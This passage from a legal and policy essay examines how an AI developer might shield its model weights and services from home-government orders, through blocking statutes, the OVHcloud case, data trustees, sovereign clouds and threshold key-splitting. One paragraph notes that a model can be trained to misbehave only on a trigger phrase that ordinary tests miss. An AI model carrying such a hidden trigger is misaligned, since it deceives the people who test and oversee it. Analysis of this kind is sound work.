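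Planning also tends to produce conflicts that an American court can remove or disregard. Bank secrecy laws protect customers, who can usually waive the protection, and in *Doe v. United States* (1988) the Supreme Court allowed a judge to order an account holder to sign a consent form addressed to his foreign banks. An AI company owns its weights, so if the only foreign rule blocking disclosure protects the owner's secrets, an American judge can order the company to consent, and the conflict may well disappear. Private arrangements are weaker still, because a contract or bylaw requiring a director in Geneva to ignore American orders is not Swiss law, and comity doesn't require a judge to respect it.

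A conflict between laws would therefore help the company resist only if it came from a law that protects the foreign state's own interests, which the company cannot waive. Several governments have passed such laws.

### Blocking rules and their penalties

| Law | What it forbids | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| France, Law 68-678 (1968) | Giving foreign authorities information that touches on essential national interests, or supplying evidence for foreign proceedings outside treaty channels | Six months in prison and €18,000; €90,000 for a company |
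| EU, General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 48 | Treating a foreign order as enough reason to transfer personal data, unless a treaty supports it | €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher |
| China, Data Security Law, Article 36 (2021) | Giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without government approval | 5 million yuan and loss of the business licence; 500,000 yuan for responsible managers |
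| EU, Regulation 2271/96 | Complying with listed American sanctions laws, chiefly on Cuba and Iran | Set by each member state; €500,000 in Germany |

France's law is the oldest of the four, and American judges have long been used to ignoring it. Its only well-known conviction dates from 2007, when France's highest court upheld a €10,000 fine on a lawyer who had sought evidence for an American lawsuit. The French government has since tried to make the law more credible. Since 2022, SISSE, an office in the economy ministry, has issued formal opinions on whether the law covers a particular demand, and the company can pass these opinions on to the foreign authority. The government described this procedure and confirmed the penalties in its March 2026 reply to *Décision d'un tribunal canadien concernant OVHcloud*, a written question from the deputy Lachaud.

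GDPR Article 48 carries much larger fines but covers only personal data, and it still allows transfers on the regulation's other grounds. It is uncertain whether the article covers model weights. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so a company could argue that its weights contain personal data. Few AI companies would want to do so, because European regulators would hold them to that position in every other dispute.

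China's rule is the one a foreign company is most likely to take seriously, because the government that approves disclosures also decides whether the company can stay in business. The rule is of little practical use to an American AI company, since storing weights in China to keep them from the US government would give the Chinese government access to them instead.

These three laws deal with disclosure. Regulation 2271/96 instead forbids European companies to cut off business when American sanctions laws require them to. That makes it the closest existing model for a host state that wants an AI service to keep running after the US government has ordered it to stop.

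The Court of Justice of the European Union explained how the regulation works in *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021). Bank Melli, an Iranian state-owned bank, had a branch in Hamburg that relied on Telekom Deutschland for phone and internet service. In November 2018, days after the United States restored its sanctions on the bank, Telekom cancelled all the branch's contracts without giving a reason. Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States.

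The judges held that the prohibition applies even if no American official has given the company an order. A company may still end a contract without giving a reason. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that it was complying with the sanctions, it has to prove that it had another reason. A national court can cancel the termination unless doing so would have disproportionate consequences for the company. In deciding this, the court should consider how much the company could lose in the United States and whether it had asked the European Commission for an exemption, which Telekom had not.

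This gives a host state a useful tool, since a German judge can order a German company to keep a line connected. But the ruling also leaves considerable room for American pressure, because the more a company depends on the American market, the stronger its case for giving in. An American AI company with most of its revenue at home would have the strongest case. The regulation also applies only to the American laws listed in its annex. European customers couldn't rely on it when the Commerce Department's restrictions led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, because the annex doesn't include American export controls. The Commission could propose adding those controls.

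### The Canadian order against OVHcloud

OVHcloud, a French cloud company, faced a conflict between two countries' laws in 2024. On April 19, a court in Ontario ordered the company and its Canadian subsidiary to give the Royal Canadian Mounted Police subscriber details and connection data for four internet addresses. The servers were in France, Britain and Australia. The police did not ask for the content of any messages or suspect OVHcloud of a crime.

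According to heise online's *Canadian Court*, which drew on the court papers, the Montreal subsidiary had no technical access to its parent company's data. SISSE wrote in May 2024 and again in January 2025 that direct disclosure would break the 1968 law. The French justice ministry promised to speed up a treaty request if Canada made one. OVHcloud had already preserved the data, so everyone involved was willing for the police to have it and disagreed only about how they should get it.

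On September 25, 2025, Judge Heather Perkins-McVey upheld the order against both companies. *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), a critical account by a Canadian privacy lawyer, describes her reasoning. She found that the French parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada, partly because the group has data centres there and its website presents it as one global business. She accepted that the French law applied but saw no real risk of prosecution, because France rarely enforces it. She also considered the treaty optional and thought Canada's interest in national security outweighed comity.

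The lawyer seems most troubled that the judge discounted a valid French law because France rarely enforces it. The lawyer also objects that a subsidiary does not control its parent. OVHcloud's Canadian staff had once helped the police get details about an address in Germany, which no law prohibited, and the judge treated this as a sign that they controlled foreign data. If an AI company's London staff fetch files from Virginia as a favour to the British police, they may be creating evidence of control that could support a later order.

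Ontario's courts sometimes give weight to foreign law. In 2024 BMW's German parent won a ruling in a class action about how to reconcile its duty to produce documents with European privacy law, according to Fasken (2024), the law firm that represented it. But BMW was trying to produce documents in a lawful form, and its opponents were private plaintiffs. Canadian judges have also been willing to take jurisdiction over AI companies based elsewhere. The National Law Review reports that an Ontario court allowed a copyright case against OpenAI to proceed although the company's servers, staff and headquarters are outside the province.

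OVHcloud asked Ontario's Superior Court to review the decision in late October 2025. The court doesn't seem to have published a ruling. OVHcloud (2026) confirmed on July 31 that Canada had since charged both companies with failing to comply with the order and with obstruction of justice. OVHcloud said it would fight the charges and that France could still process a treaty request within weeks.

OVHcloud had almost every advantage that is supposed to count in a comity analysis. It was an innocent third party based in the country whose law it invoked, its government supported it in writing, and a quick lawful alternative was available. A company withholding its own weights from its own government would have none of these advantages, except possibly a government's written support.

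### Comparing the two penalties

A company facing opposite orders can estimate the cost of each choice by multiplying the penalty by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose the example company keeps a copy of its weights and its safety-test records on a server near Paris, and an American grand jury demands them. For simplicity, this example treats a euro as equal to a dollar.

If the company refuses, it faces fines for contempt. Federal law sets no maximum for fines meant to force compliance, but in the Chinese banks' case the fine was $50,000 a day. A grand jury can normally sit for 18 months, or about 540 days, so fines at that rate could reach $27 million. If there is an 80% chance that the company will have to pay, the expected cost of refusing is $21.6 million.

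If the company complies with the American order, it can be fined at most €90,000 under the 1968 law. A 5% chance of enforcement probably overstates the risk, given the law's record, and even then the expected fine is only €4,500. If the fine were certain, it would still be less than two days of American fines. At a 5% chance of enforcement, the maximum fine would have to be $432 million to change the company's decision.

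If the files contain personal data and the GDPR applies, however, the company could be fined up to $400 million on annual revenue of $10 billion. Complying would then cost more on average than refusing if the chance of the full fine is above 5.4%. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, but they do impose large fines. Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 over transfers of personal data to the United States. If the likely fine were only a tenth of the maximum, complying would cost more only if the chance of that fine exceeded 54%.

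So a blocking statute changes the company's choice when the statute's penalties grow with the company's size and the regulator has a record of imposing them. Even then, the American judge can raise the daily fine if the company still refuses, whereas the French and European maximums are fixed by statute. At $500,000 a day, the expected cost of refusing rises to $216 million, and the company should comply with the American order unless the chance of the full European fine is above 54%.

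Comparing fines also leaves out the consequences that often matter most. OVHcloud markets itself as a company that foreign governments cannot compel, so handing over the data might lose it far more in business than any court would fine it. Under the French law, whoever sends the files can also be imprisoned for six months, and that employee may not care that complying is cheaper for the company.

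The example company's Swiss keyholder could reach the opposite conclusion. Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code punishes unauthorised official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil with up to three years in prison, and it might cover surrendering a key share on an American court's demand. A keyholder with no property, family or travel plans in the United States has almost nothing to lose by refusing. Blocking laws do much more to strengthen the resolve of a person who lives under them than that of a company whose money is elsewhere. The American court can still fine the company while the keyholder refuses, though the company may then try to argue that compliance is impossible.

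### What a conflict can still buy

A company that expects to lose eventually may still want the conflict, because it takes time to resolve. More than two years after the Ontario court's order, OVHcloud had still not handed over the data. *Société Internationale* reached the Supreme Court ten years after the company sued. Delay helps an AI company more than a bank, since bank records from 2024 will be just as useful to a prosecutor in 2026, but model weights from 2024 will be of little use to anyone who wants a leading model. However, delay helps only when the government demands a file. If it orders the company to stop serving customers, a foreign statute doesn't keep the service running during the litigation.

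A conflict also brings in people who would not otherwise know about the demand. To get an opinion from SISSE, a company must tell the French government what the foreign authority wants. If the American order bans disclosure, asking for that opinion may itself be an offence. Without such a ban, a seemingly private dispute between a company and a prosecutor can become a public one between two allied countries, as it did in OVHcloud's case.

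Governments may negotiate a settlement that no judge could order. In 2009 the United States demanded the names behind as many as 52,000 accounts at the Swiss bank UBS. Switzerland told the American court that it would forbid UBS to comply and would seize the data if necessary. The two governments then agreed that Switzerland would process a request covering about 4,450 accounts. In 1983 the Cayman governor changed his mind within days of the first fines, and in 1986 Britain and the United States signed a legal assistance treaty for the islands.

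Canada may be heading for a similar bargain with Europe. Geist (2026), in *What If the U.S. Demanded This?*, suggests that closer digital ties with the European Union come with conditions, including one that would stop Canadian police and security agencies from using powers over cloud providers that conflict with EU rules on access to data. Bill C-22, which has been before the Canadian Parliament, would also let a judge authorise the police to request subscriber data from a foreign provider, rather than order the provider to produce it, as happened to OVHcloud.

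The company doesn't control these negotiations. UBS's clients had relied on Swiss secrecy, and Switzerland disclosed the identities of several thousand of them to save the bank. A host state that defended an AI company's weights could also trade them away if the United States offered a good deal, perhaps including access to the model.

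## Handing access to an independent company abroad

A blocking statute gives a company a reason to refuse an order, but the company can still obey if the fines get high enough. A data trustee removes that choice. It is an independent company that alone controls access to data on a system another company built and supplies, so the builder can truthfully tell a judge that it cannot get the data. Microsoft sold a cloud service on these terms in Germany from 2016 to 2021, and American cloud companies now offer Europeans several looser versions. No American court seems to have ruled on whether the separation works.

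### Schwartz's three kinds of cloud

Paul Schwartz's *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* (2018) contains the fullest legal argument for a trustee. Schwartz, a law professor at Berkeley, thought the judges in the Microsoft and Google warrant cases had argued about where data is stored without noticing that the two companies ran different kinds of systems.

Schwartz calls Google's scattered storage a data shard cloud. A data localization cloud keeps everything in one country or region. It is complete if staff can open the data only from there, and partial if employees elsewhere can open it too, as Microsoft's could with the emails in Dublin. A data trust cloud also keeps the data in one place, but divides the work between two companies. One manages the hardware and software, and the other, the trustee, alone controls access to the data. He calls this the "divisibility of control".

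He argues that moving data makes fairly little difference. An American judge will probably treat a request for sharded data as a domestic matter, because no foreign country has much of a stake in fragments that may soon move elsewhere. A complete localization cloud offers slightly more protection, since its provider has weaker ties to the United States and judges weigh those ties when they consider comity. But the provider still controls the data, so it has to ask the judge for leniency.

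Dividing control may also put the data outside the order entirely, because the CLOUD Act and ordinary subpoenas both depend on the control test. The manager of a trust cloud holds encrypted files that it can't read, and it has promised under foreign law not to try. It has neither a legal right to the contents nor a practical ability to get them, so it fails both versions of the test and can refer the prosecutor to the trustee.

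The trustee clearly has control of the data. If American courts have no jurisdiction over it, the prosecutor must request the data under a treaty, and German criminal procedure, for example, then governs what the trustee hands over. If they do have jurisdiction, the trustee can argue that it is only a caretaker of other people's property, closer to a storage-locker company than to a bank. Schwartz finds this argument persuasive but not certain to succeed, because American courts have long let investigators collect some records that people entrust to banks and phone companies. He also concedes that a judge may order data produced from any kind of cloud if the matter is important enough.

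His analysis is partly out of date. He expected trust clouds to fall outside the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, partly because neither company would meet its definition of a communications provider. In 2024 Congress extended that definition to almost any service provider with access to equipment that stores or carries communications, according to datenrecht, a Swiss website on data law. A company whose engineers maintain the servers might well qualify. The Act concerns people's communications, so it matters more for an AI company's chat logs than for its weights.

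### Microsoft Cloud Germany

Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance made many foreign customers wary of American cloud companies. In November 2015 Microsoft (2015) announced a German service aimed at hospitals, banks and public bodies, with data centres in Frankfurt and Magdeburg. It opened in September 2016, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Bringing Cloud Services to Germany Using Data Trustee Model*. T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, acted as trustee. It held the encryption keys and controlled entry to the buildings.

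Microsoft's engineers had no access to customer data by default. Microsoft explained that when a customer reported a fault, an engineer had to ask T-Systems for permission, stating the reason, the part of the system involved and the time needed. T-Systems checked the request, opened that part and watched the engineer work. Access ended automatically when the time ran out, and the logs went somewhere Microsoft couldn't reach. T-Systems also escorted Microsoft's staff and contractors around the data centres.

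Machines in a cloud use digital certificates to recognise each other, so a company that can issue its own certificates might be able to create an impostor machine that the others would trust. To prevent this, the designers required an outside authority to approve every new certificate. The two sites exchanged data over a private line leased from a German provider. Microsoft copied only a small index to its other regions. The index included customers' domain names, and Microsoft used it to direct people to the right country before they typed a password.

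T-Systems handled all requests from governments and private litigants. Microsoft stated in its compliance guide, which Schwartz quotes, that it was "unable to comply" with them because it had neither custody of the data nor access to it.

Microsoft could not read a customer's files, enter a data centre or issue a certificate on its own, but it still wrote the software. Nextcloud's *Microsoft and Telekom no longer offer cloud storage under German jurisdiction*, a blog post by a competitor, noted that a foreign government could perhaps force Microsoft to add a back door. T-Systems might have refused a suspicious update, but finding a well-hidden back door in another company's enormous code base would probably have been harder.

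T-Systems was itself exposed to pressure from the United States, because its parent, Deutsche Telekom, owned most of T-Mobile US. Owning an American subsidiary gives the American government a valuable business to threaten, though it doesn't by itself give American courts authority over a German parent in every kind of case.

The service never faced that test in public. In August 2018 Microsoft stopped accepting new customers and adding features, saying that customers' needs had shifted and that the service's isolation limited the flexibility and consistency it could offer them. According to Nextcloud, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the service was overpriced, performed badly and had lost Microsoft more than €100 million. In September 2020, according to Microsoft's *Welcome to Azure Germany*, the company set a closing date of October 29, 2021. It urged customers to move to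 its new German data centres, which were part of its global network and had no trustee.

Microsoft seems to have stopped selling the service because too few customers would pay extra for one that lagged behind the ordinary service. Congress had passed the CLOUD Act five months earlier, but the Act is a less likely cause, because on Schwartz's reading it made a trustee more useful. The lag may be a bigger problem for an AI company, since its customers probably care even more about having the latest version.

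### The sovereign clouds of 2025 and 2026

European interest revived in 2025, when governments began to worry that the United States might cut off their cloud services as well as read their data. The new services are usually called sovereign clouds, and they differ mainly in who owns the company that runs the machines.

Amazon owns the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which it launched in January 2026. Only EU residents operate it. In *AWS Launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and Announces Expansion Across Europe*, Amazon promises that the cloud can run indefinitely if it loses contact with the rest of the world, and that authorised staff in the EU can use a replica of the source code in exceptional cases. The cloud operates through a dedicated parent company and three German subsidiaries, according to PPC Land's *AWS launches European Sovereign Cloud to address data sovereignty concerns*.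 Three of the advisory board's five members are Amazon employees, and the other two are independent. AWS says the whole board is legally obliged to act in the sovereign cloud's best interest.

Under Amazon's *AWS Unveils New Sovereign Controls and Governance Structure*, the managing director has the same duty. But the subsidiaries are GmbHs, a common form of German private company whose shareholders can ordinarily give the managing director binding instructions and dismiss a director who ignores them. The company's articles can restrict these powers, and a director need not obey an instruction to break the law. Still, the arrangement offers better protection against a severed network connection than against a US government order to Amazon.

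Microsoft made its own European commitments in April 2025. It promised that a board of European nationals would oversee its European data centres, and that it would go to court against any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. It also said it would store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if a court forced it to suspend those services. In June 2025 it added a scheme in which staff living in Europe approve and monitor remote access by engineers elsewhere. These staff play a similar role to the escorts in Magdeburg, but they work for Microsoft, so on Schwartz's argument Microsoft still has control.

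Two French ventures resemble the original trustee more closely. Bleu, owned by the telecoms company Orange and the consultancy Capgemini, runs Microsoft's software. S3NS, controlled by the defence company Thales, runs Google's. Both were set up to qualify for SecNumCloud, a French government security certification that limits any one non-European shareholder to a 24% stake and all of them together to 39%. S3NS obtained the certification in December 2025.

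| Service | Who owns the operator | Who holds the keys | Who writes the updates | If Washington orders the American company to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon | AWS staff in the EU, or customers who manage their own | Amazon | EU staff could carry on with the copied code, if the German directors defied their owner |
| Microsoft's own European cloud | Microsoft | Microsoft, or customers who manage their own | Microsoft | Microsoft sues; partners may use the code in Switzerland |
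| Bleu | Orange and Capgemini | Bleu or its customers | Microsoft | Bleu runs what it has and may use the code in Switzerland |
| S3NS | Thales, with Google as a minority partner | S3NS or its customers | Google, with checks by S3NS | S3NS runs what it has, without new versions |

In every row of the table, an American company writes the updates. Bleu and S3NS could refuse to switch off their machines, and no American parent could overrule them. But a cloud service that stops receiving security fixes becomes dangerous to use, probably within months. Microsoft's code in Switzerland would help only if a partner had engineers who understood it and the tools to build and install it. The partner would also need the right to use the code, because otherwise keeping the service going would infringe Microsoft's copyright.

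### What Microsoft told the Senate, and the Cologne opinion

On June 10, 2025, a French Senate committee investigating public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. The senators asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data held by Microsoft would never go to the American government without France's consent. Carniaux said he could not, but that no such transfer had ever happened. He said Microsoft examines each request, contests those it considers unfounded and tries to redirect investigators to the customer.

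The companies' main reply to such worries is that these demands are rare. *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*, a paper by the law firm CMS, collects their figures. In the second half of 2024, Microsoft received 173 requests from police around the world for business customers' cloud data. It gave American investigators content belonging to five non-American businesses with data stored outside the United States, none of them in the EU or the European Free Trade Association. Amazon reports that it has not given the American government any business or government customer's content from abroad since it began counting in 2020.

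These figures should reassure a hospital in Lyon, but they are weak evidence about model weights. They come mostly from ordinary criminal investigations, in which prosecutors have little reason to provoke a diplomatic row. Carniaux's answer is the relevant one when a government badly wants a particular model.

A legal opinion from the University of Cologne supports his reading of the law. The German interior ministry commissioned the opinion, which is dated March 2025 and became public that December after a freedom of information request. It relies on a 1959 decision in which the Second Circuit held that any officer who can have a branch's records sent to head office for company business has enough control to send them to the government. By that reasoning, a judge could order an American parent to instruct its German subsidiary to hand over data. This covers Amazon's German companies and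 Microsoft's own data centres, but not Bleu or S3NS, whose owners are French.

European ownership offers only partial protection, because American courts can also claim jurisdiction over foreign companies that do business in the United States. The opinion cites a lawsuit against Scrutinizer, a German software company with no American office or staff. Scrutinizer had found 156 American customers through its English-language website and earned about $200,000 from them. A federal appeals court held that this was enough to make it answer the suit, which concerned its American business. A trustee that wants to avoid American jurisdiction should probably turn American customers away. Capgemini and Thales both have large American operations, which makes them awkward owners for a company that may have to defy the American government.

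The ministry also asked whether an American provider could avoid having to hand over data by locking itself out of its own cloud. The University of Cologne opinion accepts that a provider without the key would probably not have control of the data, and that the Stored Communications Act doesn't forbid the arrangement. But it doubts that the arrangement is safe, because American courts expect parties to preserve evidence they know may be relevant to a case, and police can formally require a provider to preserve particular data. A provider that can't do so risks fines or prosecution. heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data* gave this warning some prominence and also quoted lawyers who think Europeans can still use Microsoft's office software lawfully.

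The warning is fair for a provider that discards its key, but a trustee can preserve data. *In re NTL* (2007), which both Schwartz and the opinion cite, suggests a more specific danger, that independent ownership is of little use to a company that keeps a right to get its material back. After a corporate reorganisation, a company's documents had ended up with a separate company, but an agreement let the first company ask for them. The judge held that the first company therefore controlled the documents, and penalised it because they had not been preserved.

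### What a trustee for model weights would have to hold

The files in Magdeburg came from customers, and Microsoft never needed its own copy. A model's weights, however, start out in the developer's data centre, and the developer needs them there to serve customers and build the next version. If the example company gave a copy of its weights to a trustee near Zurich, an American court could order the company to hand over the copy it still had in Virginia. A trustee can keep the weights from the home state only if the developer deletes every copy it has, which a company with a business to run is unlikely to do.

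A trustee could instead keep a model in service abroad after the home state has ordered the developer to withdraw or change it. The contract would have to let the trustee run the model for a fixed period and deny the developer any right to recall it, switch it off or direct how the trustee uses it. Otherwise, an American judge could order the developer to exercise that right. Investors would have to accept that a foreign company could keep selling the developer's most valuable product against their wishes.

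The trustee would also need everything else the service depends on. It should own its chips or rent them from a company without an American parent, because an American parent can receive an order too. It needs the software that runs the model and the tools to repair it. It has to control the login system and the certificates, since a model that must check in with a server in California stops working if that server is shut off. The filters that catch dangerous requests are often separate models, so it needs copies of those. It must be able to bill customers and pay engineers even if the developer's accounts are frozen. If any of these stays in the United States, the US government can stop the service even though the trustee holds the weights.

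New versions of the model are harder to check than new software, because a trustee's engineers can at least try to read software, but nobody can read a file of weights and tell how the model will behave. The trustee would have to test each version, hold it back for a while and keep the old one in case something was wrong. This would give real protection against a secret order to change the model's behaviour, because customers abroad would stay on the old version while the trustee examined the new one. The protection would be incomplete, since developers can train a model to misbehave only when it sees a particular phrase, and ordinary tests could easily miss that.

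The Pentagon's copies of Claude already work similarly. Anthropic cannot reach them, but the department still relies on Anthropic for new versions. A trustee in Zurich would also depend on the developer for updates, and would have much less bargaining power. If the updates stopped, its service would remain usable only as long as customers accepted an ageing model, which might be a year.

The trustee could avoid this by learning to train models itself. That would take researchers, training data and many more chips, and by then the trustee would be a rival AI company with a head start from the developer.

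The original German arrangement fits an AI company's customer data much better than its weights. A trustee could hold the keys to European customers' conversations, or to the small files of adjustments that tailor a model to a particular bank. The developer doesn't own this material and can run its business without reading it, so it could tell an American judge what Microsoft said about Magdeburg. The developer would have to stop training on those conversations. It would also have to let the trustee run the machines that process them, because a question must be in readable form for a model to answer it.

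Even then, the customers would depend on one company in one country. The Swiss government could order the trustee to open the files, or someone could bribe or frighten the few employees with the keys into opening them. Splitting a key among holders in several countries is meant to remove that weakness.

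## Dividing decryption keys among people in several countries

The mathematics for splitting a key among several people is nearly fifty years old and provably sound. The difficulties come from the people who hold the pieces and the governments they live under.

### Shamir's threshold scheme

The simplest way to divide a key is to cut it into pieces, but this works badly. If five people each held a fifth of the digits, losing any one piece would lose the company the key, and a government with four pieces would have to guess only the last fifth. Physical locks work better, but the number needed grows quickly with the size of the group. Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) begins with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They need 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. The example company's three-of-five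 rule would require ten locks and six keys per person.

Shamir's solution was a threshold scheme, which splits a key into *n* shares so that any *k* of them restore it and fewer reveal nothing. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola. The company chooses a curve that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, then gives each keyholder a different point on the curve. The curve is a straight line if two keyholders must agree and a parabola if three must.

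Suppose the key is 7. (A real key can have 78 digits.) The company picks two more numbers at random, say 3 and 5, which give the curve 7 + 3*x* + 5*x*². It calculates the curve's height at five values of *x*, divides each height by the prime number 17, and hands out the remainders.

| Keyholder | *x* | 7 + 3*x* + 5*x*² | Share (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 33 | 16 |
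| Canada | 3 | 61 | 10 |
| Switzerland | 4 | 99 | 14 |
| Japan | 5 | 147 | 11 |

Any three shares are enough to work out where the curve crosses the axis. For the American, British and Canadian shares, the formula is three times the American share, minus three times the British, plus the Canadian: 45 − 48 + 10 = 7. For the Canadian, Swiss and Japanese shares, the multipliers are 10, −15 and 6, which give 100 − 210 + 66 = −44. Adding 17 three times gives 7 again.

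Now suppose the American and British governments have obtained their two shares and nothing else. They can work out that the key is the Canadian share minus 3. But the Canadian share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each possibility gives a different key, so all seventeen keys are still equally likely. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the two shares contain no information about the key. (The remainders matter here. With ordinary numbers, the size of the shares would give hints.)

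The company would split only the key this way. It would encrypt the weights with an ordinary cipher, which can handle a file of any size, and each share of the key would be short enough to fit on a smart card.

The proof covers the shares but not the machines that handle them. The computer that creates the key briefly holds all of it, and so does any computer that reassembles it. Shamir imagined a company whose executives insert their cards into a device that builds a temporary copy of the key, signs a cheque and destroys the copy. If the example company's device were in Virginia, an engineer acting under a secret order could make it save the key, and nobody would need the keyholders again. Newer methods let each keyholder do part of the decryption without anyone assembling the key, but the decrypted weights still end up on somebody's machine.

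The company can also issue five new shares without changing the key, by drawing a new curve through the same starting point. A government that got one share in 2026 and two more in 2028 could not combine them to recover the key if the company had replaced the shares in between. But the keyholders have to destroy the old shares, because anyone who collects three of them can still open the file.

### How many shares one country can hold

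Let *a* be the largest number of shares within any one state's reach. If *a* is at least *k*, that state can unlock the weights alone, so the company needs *a* ≤ *k* − 1.

A state can also stop the company from unlocking its weights by detaining the keyholders in its territory or forbidding them to take part. That leaves *n* − *a* shares elsewhere, and unlocking takes at least *k*, so the company also needs *a* ≤ *n* − *k*.

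Adding the two conditions gives 2*a* ≤ *n* − 1, which means that every state must have less than half of the shares. Two countries can't satisfy this, since one of them must have at least half. For example, if the United States can't unlock the weights without Switzerland, then Switzerland has a veto, and the only way to remove it is to let the United States unlock the weights alone. Three countries are enough. With one share in each and any two shares needed to unlock the weights, *a* is 1 and both limits are 1.

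Shamir recommended setting *n* to 2*k* − 1, which makes the two limits equal. The example company's three-of-five scheme follows this rule, so both limits are two. Each of its five countries has one share, so no state can decrypt or block decryption alone. This would still be true if the company put two shares in one country, two in another and one in a third.

However, allies that act together count as a single state in this calculation, so the American, British and Canadian governments, with three shares between them, exceed both limits. Together they could unlock the weights, or prevent the company from unlocking them, because the Swiss and Japanese keyholders would be one share short. All three countries belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes Australia and New Zealand.

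One remedy is to move the Canadian share to a country outside the alliance, perhaps Brazil, which leaves the allies with two shares. Another is to add two keyholders outside the alliance and require four of seven shares, so that any three keyholders could neither unlock the weights nor prevent the others from doing so. Requiring four of the existing five shares would also stop the allies from unlocking the weights, but any two countries could then prevent the weights from being unlocked.

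The rule can also require keyholders from particular countries. In *How to (Really) Share a Secret* (1990), Gustavus Simmons, who worked at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, gave the example of a treaty under which nothing happens unless at least two Russians and two Americans agree. The example company could require that its three keyholders always include the Swiss or the Japanese one, for instance by encrypting the file a second time with a key that only those two people have. Of the ten possible groups of three, this rules out only the American, British and Canadian one. The drawback is that Switzerland and Japan, acting together, could now block the company. The three allies could still block it too.

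Simmons also described shares that are useless, even when combined, until someone sends one more piece of information. This would protect the company against a conspiracy among its keyholders. But whoever held the extra piece could block decryption by withholding it, and that person's government could force them to do so.

All these sums depend on where the keyholders are on a given day. If the Swiss and Japanese keyholders both fly to a conference in San Francisco carrying their shares, the United States has three shares within reach for a week.

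### Copies compared with shares

Instead of dividing the keys, the company could give each of the five people a complete, usable copy of the weights. The model would then be very hard to lose, but each of the five governments could obtain it by seizing a single copy.

Suppose each of five governments has an independent 10% chance of obtaining whatever is on its territory. If each country holds a full copy of the weights, the chance that at least one government obtains them is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, which is about four times the 10% risk of keeping one copy in one country.

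With a three-of-five split, at least three governments have to succeed. There are ten ways for exactly three to do so and five ways for exactly four:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

That is about 0.9%, and the three governments would still have to pool their shares and find a copy of the encrypted file.

If each keyholder also has a 10% chance of becoming unavailable through arrest, illness or a lost card, the same arithmetic gives the chance that the company locks itself out.

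| Shares needed, out of five | Chance that governments get enough shares | Chance that the company is locked out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three is the only choice that keeps both risks below 1%. A company that cared much more about seizure than about losing a stored copy might reasonably choose four.

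The result depends heavily on the 10% figure, which is invented because nobody has data on how often governments obtain key shares. The United States, as the home state, surely has a much higher chance of getting its keyholder's share. If its chance is 90% and each other government's is 10%, the chance that three or more governments succeed rises to 4.7%. If every government had a 50% chance, splitting the key would be no safer than keeping a single copy in one country, and at 60% it would be less safe, with a 68% chance of failure. Splitting a key makes a fairly safe arrangement much safer, but it doesn't protect a company whose keyholders will probably all give in.

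### When governments succeed together

The 0.9% also assumes that the governments act separately. Suppose instead that the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada decide together whether to try to get the weights, and have a 10% chance of getting all three of their shares and otherwise get none. The chance that governments can unlock the weights is then 10%, almost twelve times as high. Although people in five countries hold shares, the company is as exposed as if it had left one copy in one place. The Swiss and Japanese shares make no difference, because the allies don't need them and two shares aren't enough to unlock the weights.

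Several governments can succeed at the same time without coordinating. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a crisis, such as a war scare, in which every government presses hard and each has an 80% chance of success. In normal times each has a 6.3% chance, so each government's overall chance is still 10%. The chance that at least three succeed rises from 0.9% to 4.9%, almost entirely because of the crisis. With full copies, a second stolen copy adds little harm, so the chance that at least one government succeeds matters most. That chance falls from 41% to 31% because more of the successes happen at the same time.

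Dividing a key among five people loses much of its advantage when something affects all of them at once. Their smart cards could share a flaw if they are all the same model, or a law firm that advises all five could back down under pressure. Their employer is also a shared weakness if an American court can order the company to instruct all five. The company would do better with keyholders who have different employers, equipment and lawyers, and whose governments don't routinely help each other.

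### Forethought's proposal for an international project

The most detailed proposal for splitting model weights among countries is a plan for governments. The research organisation Forethought published it in January 2026 as *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. The plan defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project's nine founding members would be the Five Eyes countries plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Members would agree not to train the most advanced models outside the project.

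Each founding member would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the members would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. A footnote in a cross-posted version, *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, suggests using Shamir's secret-sharing scheme. If each of the nine members held one share, any six could decrypt the weights and any four could block decryption.

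| Group | Shares | Can unlock? | Can block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 1 | No | No |
| Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany | 4 | No | Yes |
| Five Eyes | 5 | No, one short | Yes |
| Everyone except the United States | 8 | Yes | Yes |

The United States would have much more power in the voting. It would hold 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The other countries could never reach two-thirds of the votes without the United States, so it could legally veto these decisions. It could not use the keys to enforce a veto, because eight other members could decrypt the model without it.

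The draft treaty in Forethought's appendix leaves out the requirement for two-thirds of the founding members. The plan lets outsiders buy 23% of the equity, but companies that buy it get no votes. If companies bought all 23% and only the remaining 77% counted, the American share of the votes would be 52/77, or 67.5%. That is just over two-thirds, so without the missing requirement the United States could make major decisions without any ally.

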